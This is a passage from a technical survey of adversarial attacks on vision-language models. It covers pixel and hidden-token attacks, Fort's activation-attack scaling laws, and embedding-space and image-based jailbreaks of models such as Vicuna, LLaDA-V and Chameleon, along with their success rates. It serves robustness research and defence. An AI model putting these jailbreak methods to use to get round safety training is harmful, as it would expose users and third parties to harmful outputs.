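where sᵢ is the similarity between vector i and a word. The attacker needs two words and an encoder that comes with a matching text encoder, but no target image. LLaVA reads the tokens that enter CLIP's last layer, and that layer's value vectors are a simple transformation of the same tokens. The attack therefore acts on almost exactly what LLaVA's language model receives, even though LLaVA never uses the last layer.

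With pixel changes limited to 16/255 and three CLIP encoders as surrogates, V-Attack averaged 0.567 on captions and 0.560 on questions across four models, compared with 0.450 and 0.411 for the best earlier method. The advertised 36% improvement is the relative gain on questions, and the relative gain on captions is 26%.

According to the supplement to *V-Attack*, an answer scores 1 if it names the target and not the original object, 0 if it names the original and not the target, and 0.5 otherwise. The average scores are therefore not success rates. An attack that made the model produce nonsense every time would score 0.5, and an average of 0.560 could mean that anywhere from 12% to 56% of answers named the target instead of the original object.

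Comparisons between versions of the attack are more informative. Nie and colleagues ran the same attack on patch tokens, and it did worse on every model they tested. The choice of vectors also matters. The attack's score on questions put to DeepSeek-VL fell from 0.636 to 0.463 when they removed the step that locates the object, and to 0.521 when they removed the extra self-attention.

### Attacking the tokens that survive compression

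Hundreds of visual tokens per image slow a language model down, so some operators compress them. A typical method ranks the tokens by how much attention they receive in the encoder and passes only the top K to the language model. Some methods also merge the remaining tokens into the ones they keep.

VEAttack weights every token equally, which wastes optimization on tokens that compression will discard. Zhang and colleagues measured this by restricting its objective to the highest-ranked tokens. When LLaVA kept only 16 tokens, its accuracy under attack was 49.7% with the usual objective and 44.4% with an objective restricted to the top 16. That objective was too narrow when LLaVA kept 192 tokens, leaving accuracy at 60.4%, compared with 55.7% for the usual one.

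Since attackers rarely know K, Zhang and colleagues' own attack, CAGE, treats it as a random number between 16 and 192. Each token's weight is its chance of survival:

πᵢ = P(K > rᵢ)

where rᵢ is the token's rank, counting from zero. The top 16 tokens have a weight of 1, a token with a rank of about 104 has a weight of one half, and tokens from rank 192 onwards have none. CAGE then maximises the weighted average distortion:

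maximise Σᵢ πᵢdᵢ / Σᵢ πᵢ, where dᵢ = 1 − cos(attacked token i, clean token i)

A second term pushes the most distorted tokens up the ranking so that compression keeps them. The table shows LLaVA's accuracy with a budget of 2/255. The rows for 64 tokens are averages over five compression methods.

| Test | Tokens kept | Unaltered images | VEAttack | CAGE | No visual tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
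| GQA (reasoning about scenes) | 576 (all) | 60.3% | 42.3% | 39.4% | 21.7% |
| GQA | 64 | 52.6% | 40.2% | 34.9% | 21.7% |
| TextVQA | 576 (all) | 57.5% | 34.7% | 26.5% | 10.3% |
| TextVQA | 64 | 53.4% | 31.1% | 18.9% | 10.3% |
| VQAv2 | 576 (all) | 74.5% | 55.8% | 49.4% | 44.3% |
| VQAv2 | 64 | 69.8% | 54.0% | 45.0% | 44.3% |

CAGE helps most on TextVQA, where the answer may depend on a few patches that contain writing. It also beats VEAttack when the model keeps all 576 tokens, so equal weighting is a poor choice even without compression.

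Zhang and colleagues found that compression keeps the tokens that VEAttack distorts most, because those tokens also receive the most attention. Methods that choose a varied set of tokens hold up slightly better. Penalising tokens whose ranking changes under random noise raised VQAv2 accuracy from 45.1% to 50.0% when the model kept 128 tokens. A detector based on the share of attention going to the top four tokens was 94% accurate, but its threshold may not suit a different attack.

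### Pushing tokens across codebook boundaries

In a model with a codebook, such as Chameleon, the encoder's vector zᵢ matters only through its nearest entry. Suppose that this is c_a and that the attacker wants c_b instead. The boundary between them is the plane halfway between the two entries, and zᵢ's distance from it is

( ‖zᵢ − c_b‖² − ‖zᵢ − c_a‖² ) / ( 2‖c_a − c_b‖ )

The attacker can reduce this distance for many patches at once and stop working on a patch once its vector is well past the boundary. For an untargeted attack, c_b can be the second-nearest entry. For a targeted attack, it can be the entry that a chosen target image produces at the same position. Every quantity in the formula is computed before the swap, so the gradient reaches the pixels without the substitute network that Rando and colleagues needed for their text-based objective.

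VEAttack's objective is poorly suited to these models. In a codebook whose entries are the single numbers 0 and 1, moving a vector from 0.05 to 0.45 doesn't change the token the language model receives, but moving another from 0.45 to 0.51 does. A large average shift may therefore change far fewer tokens than a much smaller one. Counting changed tokens is also an imperfect measure, because two entries may represent nearly the same colour or texture.

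### When a large shift leaves the answer unchanged

Attacks on the vision encoder are meant to cause wrong answers by moving its output vectors far from their original values, but a large move doesn't always make the answer wrong. In a model with a codebook, the attack fails whenever each vector still maps to the same codebook entry. In models without a codebook, the most common reason for failure may be that the question is easy to guess. LLaVA answers 44.3% of VQAv2 questions correctly with no visual tokens, so a correct answer after an attack doesn't prove that the model could still get information from the image.

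The type of question matters for the same reason. Pulfer and colleagues attacked the encoder of PaliGemma, a small open model, with changes of about 4.5 brightness levels per pixel value. Accuracy fell from 95.9% to 67.5% on yes/no questions, where random guessing gets about half right, and from 76.9% to 28.5% on questions that were neither yes/no nor about numbers.

Mei and colleagues attribute the weaker results on question answering to attention. In their measurements, LLaVA attended slightly less to the image when generating answers than when generating captions (0.08 against 0.10), and more to the user's words. Guessing is a simpler explanation for much of the gap. At 4/255, VEAttack left LLaVA-1.5-7B with 38.4% accuracy on VQAv2, not far from what the model achieves without an image. VT-Attack lowered accuracy to 21.4%. The two papers score answers differently, but accuracy that low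 suggests that VT-Attack's images hid information and also led the model to wrong answers it wouldn't have guessed.

A shift can also miss the part of the image that the question is about. In one of Mei and colleagues' failed attacks, the user asked about the brand of a monitor, and the altered image still contained enough information for a correct answer. Wang and colleagues found that shifting patch tokens works less well on complex images. VEAttack averages over all tokens, which can hide a few that have hardly moved.

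How far an attack moves the tokens also doesn't reliably predict the damage. When Mei and colleagues maximised the Euclidean distance between clean and attacked tokens at 4/255, LLaVA's caption score fell only to 39.6, compared with 7.1 when they used cosine similarity. They suspect that the Euclidean attack concentrates its changes in a few dimensions to which the projector may not be sensitive. With cosine similarity, larger pixel changes kept moving the tokens further, but the damage levelled off at about 8/255.

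Finally, the attacker may have computed the shift on weights that differ from the deployed encoder's. Pulfer and colleagues attacked image classifiers using the public version of DINOv2. Accuracy under attack was 0.2% when the classifier used that version unchanged, 10.4% when its developers had lightly adapted the encoder with LoRA, and 92.4% when they had fully retrained it for the task. VLM developers often retrain their encoders too, so an image that greatly changes the public encoder's tokens may have little effect on the deployed model's.

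## Changing the hidden visual tokens directly

A pixel attacker has to find an image whose tokens cause the wrong output. An attacker who can write to V can search for the tokens themselves:

maximise log g(y | V + η, q)

Here g(y | V + η, q) is the probability that the language model assigns to the target text y, and η is any change the attacker chooses to make to the visual tokens.

The search works like a pixel attack on the output, except that backpropagation stops at V and the attacker updates η instead of the pixels.

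Changing V directly removes several constraints. A pixel attack must keep values between 0 and 1 and still work after resizing and rounding, but an entry of V can be any number that the software's number format can hold. In a model with a codebook, an attacker who writes vectors after the swap also avoids the step function that blocks the gradient.

Changing the tokens directly saves only a modest amount of computation, because the attacker still has to run the language model forwards and backwards at every step. An attacker without the language model's weights can corrupt the tokens, but needs a surrogate model to aim for a particular text.

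### Where to make the change

In LLaVA-1.5, V is the projector's output. An attacker might instead change the encoder's output, but those changes still pass through the projector, so each row of V can only take values that the projector can produce. Writing to V itself removes that restriction and gives the attacker four times as many numbers to change. The rows of V also have the same format as word vectors, so the attacker could copy word vectors into them, which makes control of V at least as powerful as inserting 576 tokens of hidden text.

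The attacker could also change vectors deeper inside the language model. For example, by layer 20 of 32, the vectors at the question's positions already contain information from the image. Changing only the image positions at that depth leaves this information in place, and the change has only 12 layers to affect the answer. An attacker who can also change the text positions doesn't need the image at all. In the extreme case, the attacker can set the model's next word directly by changing the vector used to compute it.

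At any of these points, the attacker can change every token or only a few. Some attacks on text models add new vectors to the input and leave the existing ones unchanged. This lengthens the sequence, so a system built for exactly 576 visual tokens may reject it.

### How large a change to allow

A pixel budget roughly measures how visible a change to an image is. A token budget can't measure visibility, because nobody looks at visual tokens. An auditor can at least look up the vocabulary word nearest to an altered word vector, but continuous visual tokens have no vocabulary. A token budget therefore has to represent something else, such as the share of tokens that an eavesdropper can rewrite or the deviation that a monitoring system would flag.

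| Budget | Condition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Total norm | ‖η‖₂ ≤ ρ, over all tokens together | The attacker can concentrate the change on a few tokens |
| Relative limit per token | ‖ηᵢ‖₂ ≤ r‖vᵢ‖₂ for every token i | Every token stays close to its original value |
| Number of tokens | ηᵢ = 0 for all but k tokens | The chosen tokens can change completely |
| Penalty | Subtract λ‖η‖₂² from the objective | Large changes are possible but count against the attack |

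These budgets can permit very different attacks. Suppose all 576 tokens have length 1, so V as a whole has length √576 = 24. A total budget of 10% is then 2.4. An attacker can use it to move every token by 0.1, or to move a single token by 2.4, which is more than enough to reverse that token's direction. A relative limit of 10% per token would rule out the second attack.

With either kind of norm limit, PGD works much as it does for pixels. After each step, the attacker shrinks η, or each row of it, to fit the limit. The size of a change doesn't perfectly predict its harm, though, because Vicuna rescales every vector before each layer processes it. A change that only makes a token's vector longer may therefore have less effect than an equally large change in its direction.

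Scaling a change to each token's length doesn't make it small. Zhang and colleagues, who studied tokens on their way to a cloud server, add random noise in this form:

v̂ᵢ = vᵢ + ‖vᵢ‖₂ εᵢ

Each entry of εᵢ comes from a normal distribution with variance 1. If the formula is taken literally, the noise is about √d times as long as the token, where d is the number of entries, or about 64 times as long for LLaVA's 4,096 entries. By comparison, setting a token to zero moves it by its own length, and flipping its sign moves it by twice that.

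Limiting the size of an attacker's changes also doesn't show that the attacker has the access needed to make them. Fang, Fang and Wang (2026), in *Unveiling the Fragility of Vision-Language Models*, limit pixel changes with an ℓ∞ norm and changes to the prompt's word vectors with an ℓ2 norm. They describe the attack as black-box and say it uses only queries, but someone who can only submit text can't add an arbitrary vector to the prompt's internal representation.

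### Fort's activation experiments

The best-known measurements of what an attacker can achieve by controlling a model's internal vectors come from text models. *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (Fort, December 2023) tested eight text models with 33 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

Each experiment started with a context of random tokens and a random target text. Fort added an adjustable change to the vectors of the first a tokens, immediately after the layer that turns tokens into vectors. The Adam optimiser then had 300 steps to make the model produce the target, with no limit on the size of the change. Fort repeated this for targets of different lengths and estimated t_max, the length at which the success rate fell to 50%. The result was roughly a straight line:

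t_max = κa

The constant κ, which Fort calls the attack multiplier, is the number of output tokens an attacker can control through one input vector. Fort also tried changing only a fraction f of each vector's entries, and making one change work for n context-target pairs at once. Both weakened the attack by about the expected amount, giving t_max = κfa/n.

| Model | Entries per vector, d | Attack multiplier, κ | Input bits per output bit, χ |
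|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-33M | 768 | 27.2 | 28.9 |
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 24.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 36.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 70.1 | 15.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 128.4 | 16.3 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 104.9 | 25.0 |
| Phi-1 (1.3B) | 2,048 | 42.8 | 49.0 |
| Phi-1.5 (1.3B) | 2,048 | 78.4 | 26.8 |

The last column is what Fort calls attack resistance. For the 70-million-parameter model, the calculation goes as follows. Each vector has 512 entries of 16 bits, so an attacker who controls one vector controls 512 × 16 = 8,192 bits. The vocabulary has about 50,000 entries, so specifying one output token takes log₂ 50,000 ≈ 15.6 bits. Controlling 24.2 output tokens amounts to about 378 bits, and

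χ = 8,192 / 378 ≈ 22

The attacker thus needs roughly 22 bits of input for each bit of output. Fort writes that one such vector has 2^2048 possible values, but this appears to be a slip, because 16 × 512 bits gives 2^8192. The published values of χ use the correct product.

Fort calls χ remarkably constant, at about 16 to 25. That describes the Pythia models well, but Phi-1 needs 49 bits. κ also falls from Pythia-1.4B to Pythia-2.8B, even though the larger model has longer vectors. Vector length clearly matters, but it isn't the only influence.

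It is also unclear how exact the control is. Fort defines success as producing the complete target, but the captions of the result curves describe the fraction of target tokens that the model predicted correctly. If the curves show that fraction, κ overstates how much text an attacker can dictate word for word.

In a test on the 70M model, Fort placed unaltered tokens between the changed vector and the target. The attack was just as strong with 100 tokens in between, and with about 2,000, it still controlled around eight output tokens.

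### Comparison with token substitution

Fort then attacked the 70M model by replacing input tokens. For each of the first a positions in a 40-token context, the search tried every token in the vocabulary and kept the best one. The attacker needed to replace about eight tokens to control one output token, so the attack multiplier was 0.12, 200 times lower than for vectors.

Fort attributes most of this gap to how much information the attacker controls. A vector has 8,192 bits, about 525 times as many as a token's 15.6. If control depended on bits alone, κ would fall from 24.2 to about 0.05. The measured value of 0.12 is 2.6 times higher, which Fort considers a good match for such a simple theory. Token substitution is the more efficient attack per bit, requiring 8.3 input bits for each output bit.

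Fort attributes the difference to training, which teaches the model to respond to tokens and not to arbitrary vectors. Fort also suggests that the model may not use all 16 bits of each entry. If only about six of them mattered, the two attacks would be equally efficient, so χ depends partly on how one counts bits. The more basic measurement is the number of vector entries needed per output token, which was about 21 for the 70M model.

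### Later tests of how much one vector can control

Two later studies of text compression tested the same ability in larger models. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, placed one vector before a text and optimised it until the model could predict the text from it. With Llama-3.1-8B, one vector was enough for 1,568 tokens of text from books, or 792 tokens of random words.

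Kuratov and colleagues' results broadly agree with Fort's. For Pythia-1.4B, they could store 139 tokens of random words in one vector, close to Fort's κ of 128, although the criteria for success differ. They also found that Pythia-2.8B did worse than Pythia-1.4B. Capacity grew almost in proportion to the number of vectors, and 16 vectors could store 7,168 tokens with Llama-3.2-1B. One 32,768-bit vector reduced that model's uncertainty about the text by about 2,120 bits, or one bit for roughly every 15 bits in the vector.

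Kuratov and colleagues required 99% of the tokens to be correct, measured with teacher forcing. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) let the models generate freely. In one set of tests, vectors with 99% accuracy under teacher forcing reproduced less than 1% of the text, because the few errors fell almost entirely on the first two tokens and caused the model to get the rest wrong.

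Tarasov and colleagues avoided this by adding one target token at a time and continuing only when the model reproduced the whole text so far. With this method, Llama-3.1-8B reproduced an average of 1,438 tokens without error in free generation. One unrestricted vector can therefore make a model produce a long text exactly, but a study that reports only teacher-forced accuracy may greatly overstate an attacker's control.

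The optimised vectors also damaged the model's other abilities. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell even when the original text was still in the input, and the model lost almost all ability when it had to write out its answers. Blocking the vector's interactions in the early layers restored performance, but blocking them in the late layers had little effect, even though the vector received the most attention there. This fits the idea that a change at the input has most of its effect in the early layers. Fort reports that attacks on later layers work equally well, but ran only exploratory tests of them.

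### What these results imply for vision-language models

LLaVA's visual tokens enter the language model at the same point as the vectors in these experiments. *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images* (2024) describes projected images as soft prompts, continuous input vectors that an optimiser can adjust. Someone who can set V to any values can therefore probably make a VLM output a long text of their choice.

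*Semantic Router* (2025) goes further and assumes that, for any question and target reply, some visual embedding makes the model produce that reply. The text-model results make this plausible for replies of moderate length, but they don't prove it for every reply.

Fort's law can't predict the maximum length of output that an attack can control in LLaVA. At about 20 vector entries per output token, each of LLaVA's 4,096-entry vectors would control about 200 tokens, and all 576 would control more than 100,000. Vicuna, LLaVA's language model, can process only 4,096 tokens at once. The capacity of V is therefore unlikely to limit a hidden-token attack on this model.

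Fort suggests that multimodal models let attackers modify activations directly, because images enter the language model as vectors. But controlling raw activations gives an attacker much more power than controlling pixels, and κ doesn't measure how much control over activations an image provides.

### Embedding-space attacks on open-weight models

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can write to its input vectors. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, used this access to jailbreak four text models with about 7 billion parameters each, including Vicuna. They appended between 1 and 20 adjustable vectors to a harmful request and optimised them, without limiting the vectors' size, to make the model begin its reply with a phrase of agreement. They left the request's own vectors unchanged because altering them risked overfitting and poorer text.

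When Schwinn and colleagues optimised separate vectors for each request, the attack succeeded on at least 99.4% of requests for every model. They counted a request as a success if any attempt during the search worked, and a reply as harmful if it contained no standard refusal phrase. For Llama 2, the success rate at the first sign of agreement was only 68.5%.

They also trained one set of vectors on 130 requests and tested it on the rest of the dataset, where it succeeded on 88.8% of requests after 30 iterations. Fine-tuning the model's weights took 50 iterations to reach the same rate and used more memory. Someone with the weights can already remove a model's safety training by fine-tuning it, so the attack mainly reduces the iterations and memory needed. Developers can use the same access to test a model or train it to resist such changes.

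Vectors from the last iteration of the optimisation worked less well than earlier ones, so a lower loss on the opening phrase doesn't guarantee a useful answer.

Schwinn and colleagues also tried to recover facts about Harry Potter from a model trained to forget them. The model answered 3.6% of questions correctly without the attack and up to 30.9% with it, compared with 34.5% for the original model. However, the 30.9% includes every question for which any of many attempts was right. Sampling 100 answers to each question without an attack reached 27.8%, so most of the apparent gain may come from repeated attempts.

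*Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking* (2026) changes the request's own vectors, with a penalty on the size of the change. The visible prompt stays the same, so the attack wouldn't show up in a log of the text.

### Gradient attacks on visual tokens

There is little direct evidence from VLMs. Gupta and colleagues optimised noise on the projector's output, but they were studying transfer. *GPO-V* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers a more direct comparison with pixel attacks. It jailbreaks two diffusion VLMs, LLaDA-V and LaViDA, which start with a fully masked reply and fill it in over many passes.

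Forcing a phrase of agreement works poorly on these models because they can still refuse elsewhere in the reply. Pan and colleagues therefore made refusal words less likely at every position and chosen connecting words more likely at specific positions. They ran the attack on the encoder's output and, separately, on the pixels. The table shows the share of AdvBench's harmful requests that succeeded.

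| Model | No attack | Changed encoder output | Changed pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-V | 0.2% | 86.4% | 82.8% |
| LaViDA | 1.2% | 85.6% | 85.1% |

Pan and colleagues conclude that the choice between pixels and hidden tokens mainly affects how quickly the search converges, since the pixel attack needed more iterations. The similar success rates are plausible for a jailbreak, which has many acceptable outputs, but they don't show that pixels would work as well when the attacker wants a long, exact text.

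The comparison has other weaknesses. Pan and colleagues state no limit on how much the attack may change the encoder's output, so the two attacks may differ greatly in strength. The number of groups of connecting words may also have varied. The 86.4% for LLaDA-V matches an earlier result with one group, while the 85.6% for LaViDA matches a result with two. With two groups, the encoder-output attack on LLaDA-V reached 93.2%. If the pixel attack on that model also used two, the real gap was about 10 percentage points.

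Yazdan Parast, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *GHOST*, also optimise a hidden representation, but their final product is an image. The aim is to make a VLM report an object that isn't there. They start from c₀, a single CLIP vector that summarises a real photograph, and train a small network, Π, to convert such vectors into the target model's visual tokens. The search then looks for a new vector, c:

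minimise −log p("Yes" | Π(c), q) + λ₁ · similarity(c, object's name) + λ₂‖c − c₀‖²

The question q is whether the object is in the picture. The similarity term penalizes simply adding the object, and the last term keeps c close to the original photograph. The attacker has much less freedom than with an arbitrary η, because every visual token must come from the same vector through Π.

Next, an image generator that accepts CLIP vectors turns c into a picture, with up to four attempts. Yazdan Parast and colleagues count a success only if the VLM reports the object in the finished picture and a separate detector doesn't find it. They succeeded for 28.1% of starting images with LLaVA-1.6, 29.9% with Qwen2.5-VL and 32.4% with GLM-4.1V. When people looked at pictures made for LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen2.5-VL, they voted that the object was absent 86–89% of the time, so the VLM may have been right about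 some of the pictures.

These rates cover the whole process, so they don't measure how often the search over c succeeded on its own. Some attempts failed because the search didn't find a vector that made "Yes" likely enough within the allowed steps. Others found a suitable vector but no picture with the same effect on the VLM.

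## Which hidden states a real image can produce

Some of the vectors that GHOST found worked on the VLM but had no matching image. Any hidden-token attack can have this problem, because the encoder would never output most of the sequences that an attacker can write into V. Whether such an attack is evidence of danger from images depends on which token sequences a permitted image can produce.

### The reachable set

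For an image x and a pixel budget ε, the reachable set is

R(x) = { P(E(x + δ)) : ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, with every pixel value of x + δ between 0 and 1 }

A pixel attack can only pick from R(x), whatever its objective. A hidden-token attack with a limit on its total norm picks from a ball around the original tokens:

B(ρ) = { V′ : ‖V′ − V‖₂ ≤ ρ }

Let D(V′) be any measure of damage that depends only on the tokens and a fixed question, such as the log-probability of a target text. If the ball contains the whole of R(x), then

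max D over R(x) ≤ max D over B(ρ)

The pixel change that does the most damage produces tokens in R(x), and therefore in the ball, so a hidden-token attacker could write the same tokens. The language model would then compute the same probabilities. So the worst hidden-token attack in the ball does at least as much damage as the worst pixel change.

The argument's only assumption is that the image reaches the language model solely through V. If a model also feeds image features into its deeper layers, V has to include those features.

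Not every hidden state in the ball can be produced by a permitted image. Suppose an image has one adjustable pixel value, t, and its single token is (t, 0). Suppose also that the model answers wrongly only when the token's second entry is above 0.5. A hidden-token attacker with a radius of 1 can replace (0, 0) with (0, 1) and succeed, but changing the pixel cannot, because the second entry is 0 for every t. A successful attack in the ball may therefore have no counterpart in pixels, although a proof that nothing in the ball changes the answer would still cover every permitted image.

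"Worst" here means the true maximum, which a gradient search may not find. A successful search proves that a harmful input exists, but a failed search proves very little. On LLaVA-1.5, VMA forced most of the target replies that PGD had missed with the same pixel budget, so PGD mostly failed there because it didn't find images that existed. For the same reason, a hidden-token attack that does worse than a pixel attack inside a ball containing R(x) doesn't contradict the inequality, but shows that the hidden-token search needs improvement.

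### Converting a pixel budget into a token radius

To apply the inequality, a defender needs a radius ρ that is certain to cover R(x). The usual tool is the Lipschitz constant L, the smallest number for which

‖P(E(a)) − P(E(b))‖₂ ≤ L‖a − b‖₂

for all permitted images a and b. If each of n pixel values changes by at most ε, the Euclidean length of the whole change is at most ε√n, which gives

ρ = L · ε · √n

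LLaVA-1.5 has 338,688 pixel values, so at 8/255 the radius is about 18.3 × L.

Finding L is the hard part. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues, 2025) defines the local constant L as the largest factor by which the Jacobian J stretches any vector, anywhere in the neighbourhood. J is the matrix of rates at which each output changes with each input. Standard self-attention has no finite constant over all possible inputs. Pixel values are bounded, so LLaVA's encoder does have one, but computing a local constant exactly is NP-complete, according to *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025), and global bounds are typically too loose to be informative.

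A common workaround is to bound each layer separately and multiply the bounds, but this also multiplies the overestimates. LLaVA uses 23 of its encoder's layers, so overestimating each layer's bound by a factor of two would make the final radius 8.4 million times too large.

Attention makes such overestimates likely. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) proves a bound on attention's sensitivity that grows with the square root of the number of tokens, but the sensitivity measured on ordinary text in two language models grew only with the fourth root. For the 577 tokens in LLaVA's encoder (576 patches and the class token), the square root is about 24 and the fourth root about 4.9. The paper also constructs inputs whose sensitivity does grow with the square root, so a bound that holds for every input cannot grow more slowly. Yudin and colleagues get a closer estimate by using the attention weights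 that a particular image produces. On a large vision transformer, their estimate of the softmax step's sensitivity was off by 3.5% on average, while a classical bound was about 21 times too high.

*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025) shows how large the bound can get for a whole model. A 145-million-parameter language model with a bound below 10 correctly predicted 21% of tokens in internet text. Matching an ordinary model's 39.4% raised the bound to 10²⁶⁴. The largest value a standard 32-bit number can hold is about 3.4 × 10³⁸, so a ball with a radius like that would contain every V the software can store. The inequality would be true but would not rule out any of them.

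The approach is more practical for small networks. *SPLITZ* (2024) cuts an image classifier in two, trains the first half to have a small local Lipschitz constant L, and certifies the second half by adding random noise to its input. If changes to that input smaller than r can't alter the second half's answer, then pixel changes smaller than r/L can't either. Applying this to a VLM would mean cutting it at V and certifying an entire language model.

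Even the exact value of L would leave a lot of slack, because a ball extends equally far in every direction and R(x) doesn't.

### Why the number of dimensions doesn't settle it

LLaVA-1.5's images supply 338,688 numbers and V has 2,359,296. For a small pixel change,

P(E(x + δ)) ≈ V + Jδ

J has one column per pixel value, so the possible shifts Jδ span at most 338,688 dimensions, or about 14% of the space. To a first approximation, at least two million independent directions are out of reach. *The Feasibility and Inevitability of Stealth Attacks* (Tyukin, Higham and colleagues, 2021) uses the rank of the Jacobian in the same way to find which directions in a classifier's internal space an input can reach. Larger pixel changes make the reachable set curved but don't add dimensions to it, so it still has zero volume, and a randomly chosen V′ almost certainly has no image that produces it exactly.

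This restriction comes from the steps before and after the encoder's transformer layers. Each patch starts as 588 pixel values between 0 and 1. After the encoder, the projector maps 1,024 numbers to 4,096, so a single row of V can vary in at most a quarter of its dimensions even if an attacker fully controls the encoder's output. The transformer layers do not cause the restriction. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) prove in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* that a layer that normalises its input and adds its result back to that input, as CLIP's layers do, can produce any output if its input is unrestricted.

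It's tempting to conclude that pixel attacks have 14% of the power of hidden-token attacks, but the count doesn't support this. Let G be the gradient of the damage D with respect to V. A short hidden-token change of length ρ can raise D by about ρ‖G‖. If the change has to stay within the reachable directions, the most it can add is

ρ‖G_R‖

where G_R is the part of G that lies in those directions. If G had no particular relationship to them, ‖G_R‖/‖G‖ would be about √0.144, or 0.38, so the attacker would keep 38% of the effect. If G lay entirely within the reachable directions, the attacker would lose nothing, and if it were perpendicular to them, a small pixel change would have no first-order effect at all.

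G's direction cannot be inferred from the layer sizes. The language model was trained only on reachable tokens, which may have made it most responsive to the directions in which real images differ. This training may instead have left the model's behaviour in the other directions unconstrained, and so easier to exploit. Both seem plausible, so G's direction has to be measured.

A second problem with the count is that an attacker rarely needs an exact match. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu studied the equivalent question for text in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026). Activation steering adds a chosen vector to a language model's internal states, and they prove that, almost surely, no prompt produces the resulting states. A model accepts only finitely many prompts of a given length, so the reachable states are isolated points in a continuous space. Even if an attacker picks the vector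 so that a steered state matches a natural one, the two sequences almost surely diverge at the next token. They also searched for matching prompts on three open models and found none.

The same reasoning applies to image files. At 8/255, each stored pixel value has at most 17 permitted levels, so the number of permitted images is finite, although it has more than 416,000 digits. Almost every V′ is therefore impossible to reach exactly. But many different internal states lead to the same next word, and an image only has to produce tokens that make the target text likely. Mishra and colleagues are right that successful steering doesn't demonstrate a weakness to prompts, but their theorem concerns internal states rather than output text, so it doesn't rule out a prompt with the same visible effect.

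Tyukin and colleagues' definition of reachability suits attacks better. They call a set of internal states υ-input reachable if, for every state in the set, some input produces a state within distance υ of it. The states that inputs produce can meet this condition even if they have zero volume, just as a long enough thread can pass close to every point in a box. How closely R(x) fills the space around V has to be measured.

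### The Chameleon tokeniser experiment

Unreachable vectors made a measurable difference in an experiment by Rando and colleagues, who tried two differentiable stand-ins for the codebook swap in Chameleon's tokeniser. Both stand-ins are two-layer networks that process each of the image's vectors separately.

The embedding version converts a vector of 256 numbers directly into a vector of 4,096, the size that the language model takes as input. It was trained so that its output points in the same direction as the embedding of the correct token. The one-hot version scores each of 16,384 possible tokens and turns the scores into weights that add up to one. The language model then receives the weighted average of those tokens' embeddings.

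Rando and colleagues optimised one image for each of 80 harmful requests, using a stand-in for the tokeniser. They then tested each image once with the stand-in and once with the real tokeniser.

| Stand-in used to build the image | Success with the stand-in | Success with the real tokeniser |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding version | 70.0% | 0.0% |
| One-hot version | 71.3% | 47.5% |

Without any attack, 2.5% of the requests succeeded. Both tests used the same Chameleon model, so these images' failure to work on other models doesn't explain the drop to zero.

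In both cases the attacker changed only pixels, and every input was a real image. But the embedding version, which stands in for the real tokeniser, can output a continuous range of vectors, while the real tokeniser can output only the embeddings of its fixed tokens. The search found pixels that made the stand-in output harmful vectors lying between or beyond those embeddings. The effect vanished when the real tokeniser replaced each vector with a permitted token. In practice, the 70% figure measures a hidden-token attack controlled through pixels.

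The one-hot version can also produce vectors that the tokeniser can't, but they are always weighted averages of real token embeddings. When one token has nearly all the weight, the average is close to that token's own embedding and the swap changes little. The network divides the scores by a temperature T before converting them to weights, so a higher T spreads the weight more evenly. If only two tokens compete and their scores differ by 12, the higher-scoring token gets 99.9994% of the weight at T = 1, and the gradient is almost zero. At T = 6, it gets 88%, and the gradient is nearly 3,000 times larger. A higher temperature therefore gives the search a larger gradient to follow but moves the average further from any real token.

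| Temperature | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success with the stand-in | 12.9% | 25.6% | 34.7% | 71.3% | 46.8% | 25.6% |
| Success with the real tokeniser | 0.0% | 24.4% | 36.0% | 47.5% | 7.8% | 0.0% |

At temperatures of 2 and 4, the attack did about as well on the real tokeniser as on the stand-in. At 10, it worked on a quarter of requests with the stand-in but none with the real tokeniser.

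The paper's headline result, that jailbreak images work for 72.5% of prompts, comes from the embedding version, with images trained on 10 or 20 other requests. That version's images for single requests scored zero on the real tokeniser, so Rando and colleagues almost certainly measured the 72.5% with the stand-in in place. An attacker who can only upload a picture should expect something closer to the one-hot version's 47.5%, which was measured with a separate image for each request.

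The experiment doesn't show that codebooks protect against pixel attacks. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem with a straight-through estimator. The real tokeniser runs every time the model processes the image, and only the gradient calculation ignores the swap. Every successful attack therefore uses tokens that a real image can produce. They attacked a 7-billion-parameter language model that reads images through a tokeniser called UniTok. Its average accuracy on three question-answering tests fell from 66.9% to 10.0% with pixel changes of up to 2/255, and to 6.4% at 4/255.

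Bhagwatkar and colleagues also counted how many tokens an attack changed in two models that represent each image with 128 tokens. Attacks that failed to change the model's classification still replaced an average of 125 tokens in the smaller model and 126 in the larger. An altered image can evidently produce a very different token sequence that has much the same effect on the model.

### Near-identical images with very different embeddings

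Experiments on vision encoders suggest that small pixel changes can move an image's hidden representation far from the original, whereas the Chameleon result might suggest that they only reach nearby tokens. Salman, Shams and Liu (2024), in *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers*, took pairs of unrelated photographs and adjusted the pixels of one until its embedding, a vector of 1,024 numbers that summarises the image, matched the other's. The adjusted photographs looked unchanged, but ImageBind, the multimodal model whose encoder the study used, classified altered pictures of cats as a dog, a tiger, a racing car, a panda and a zebra. The study also found visibly different pictures, of a church, golf carts and a cauliflower, with almost the same embedding as a photograph of a boy holding a fish.

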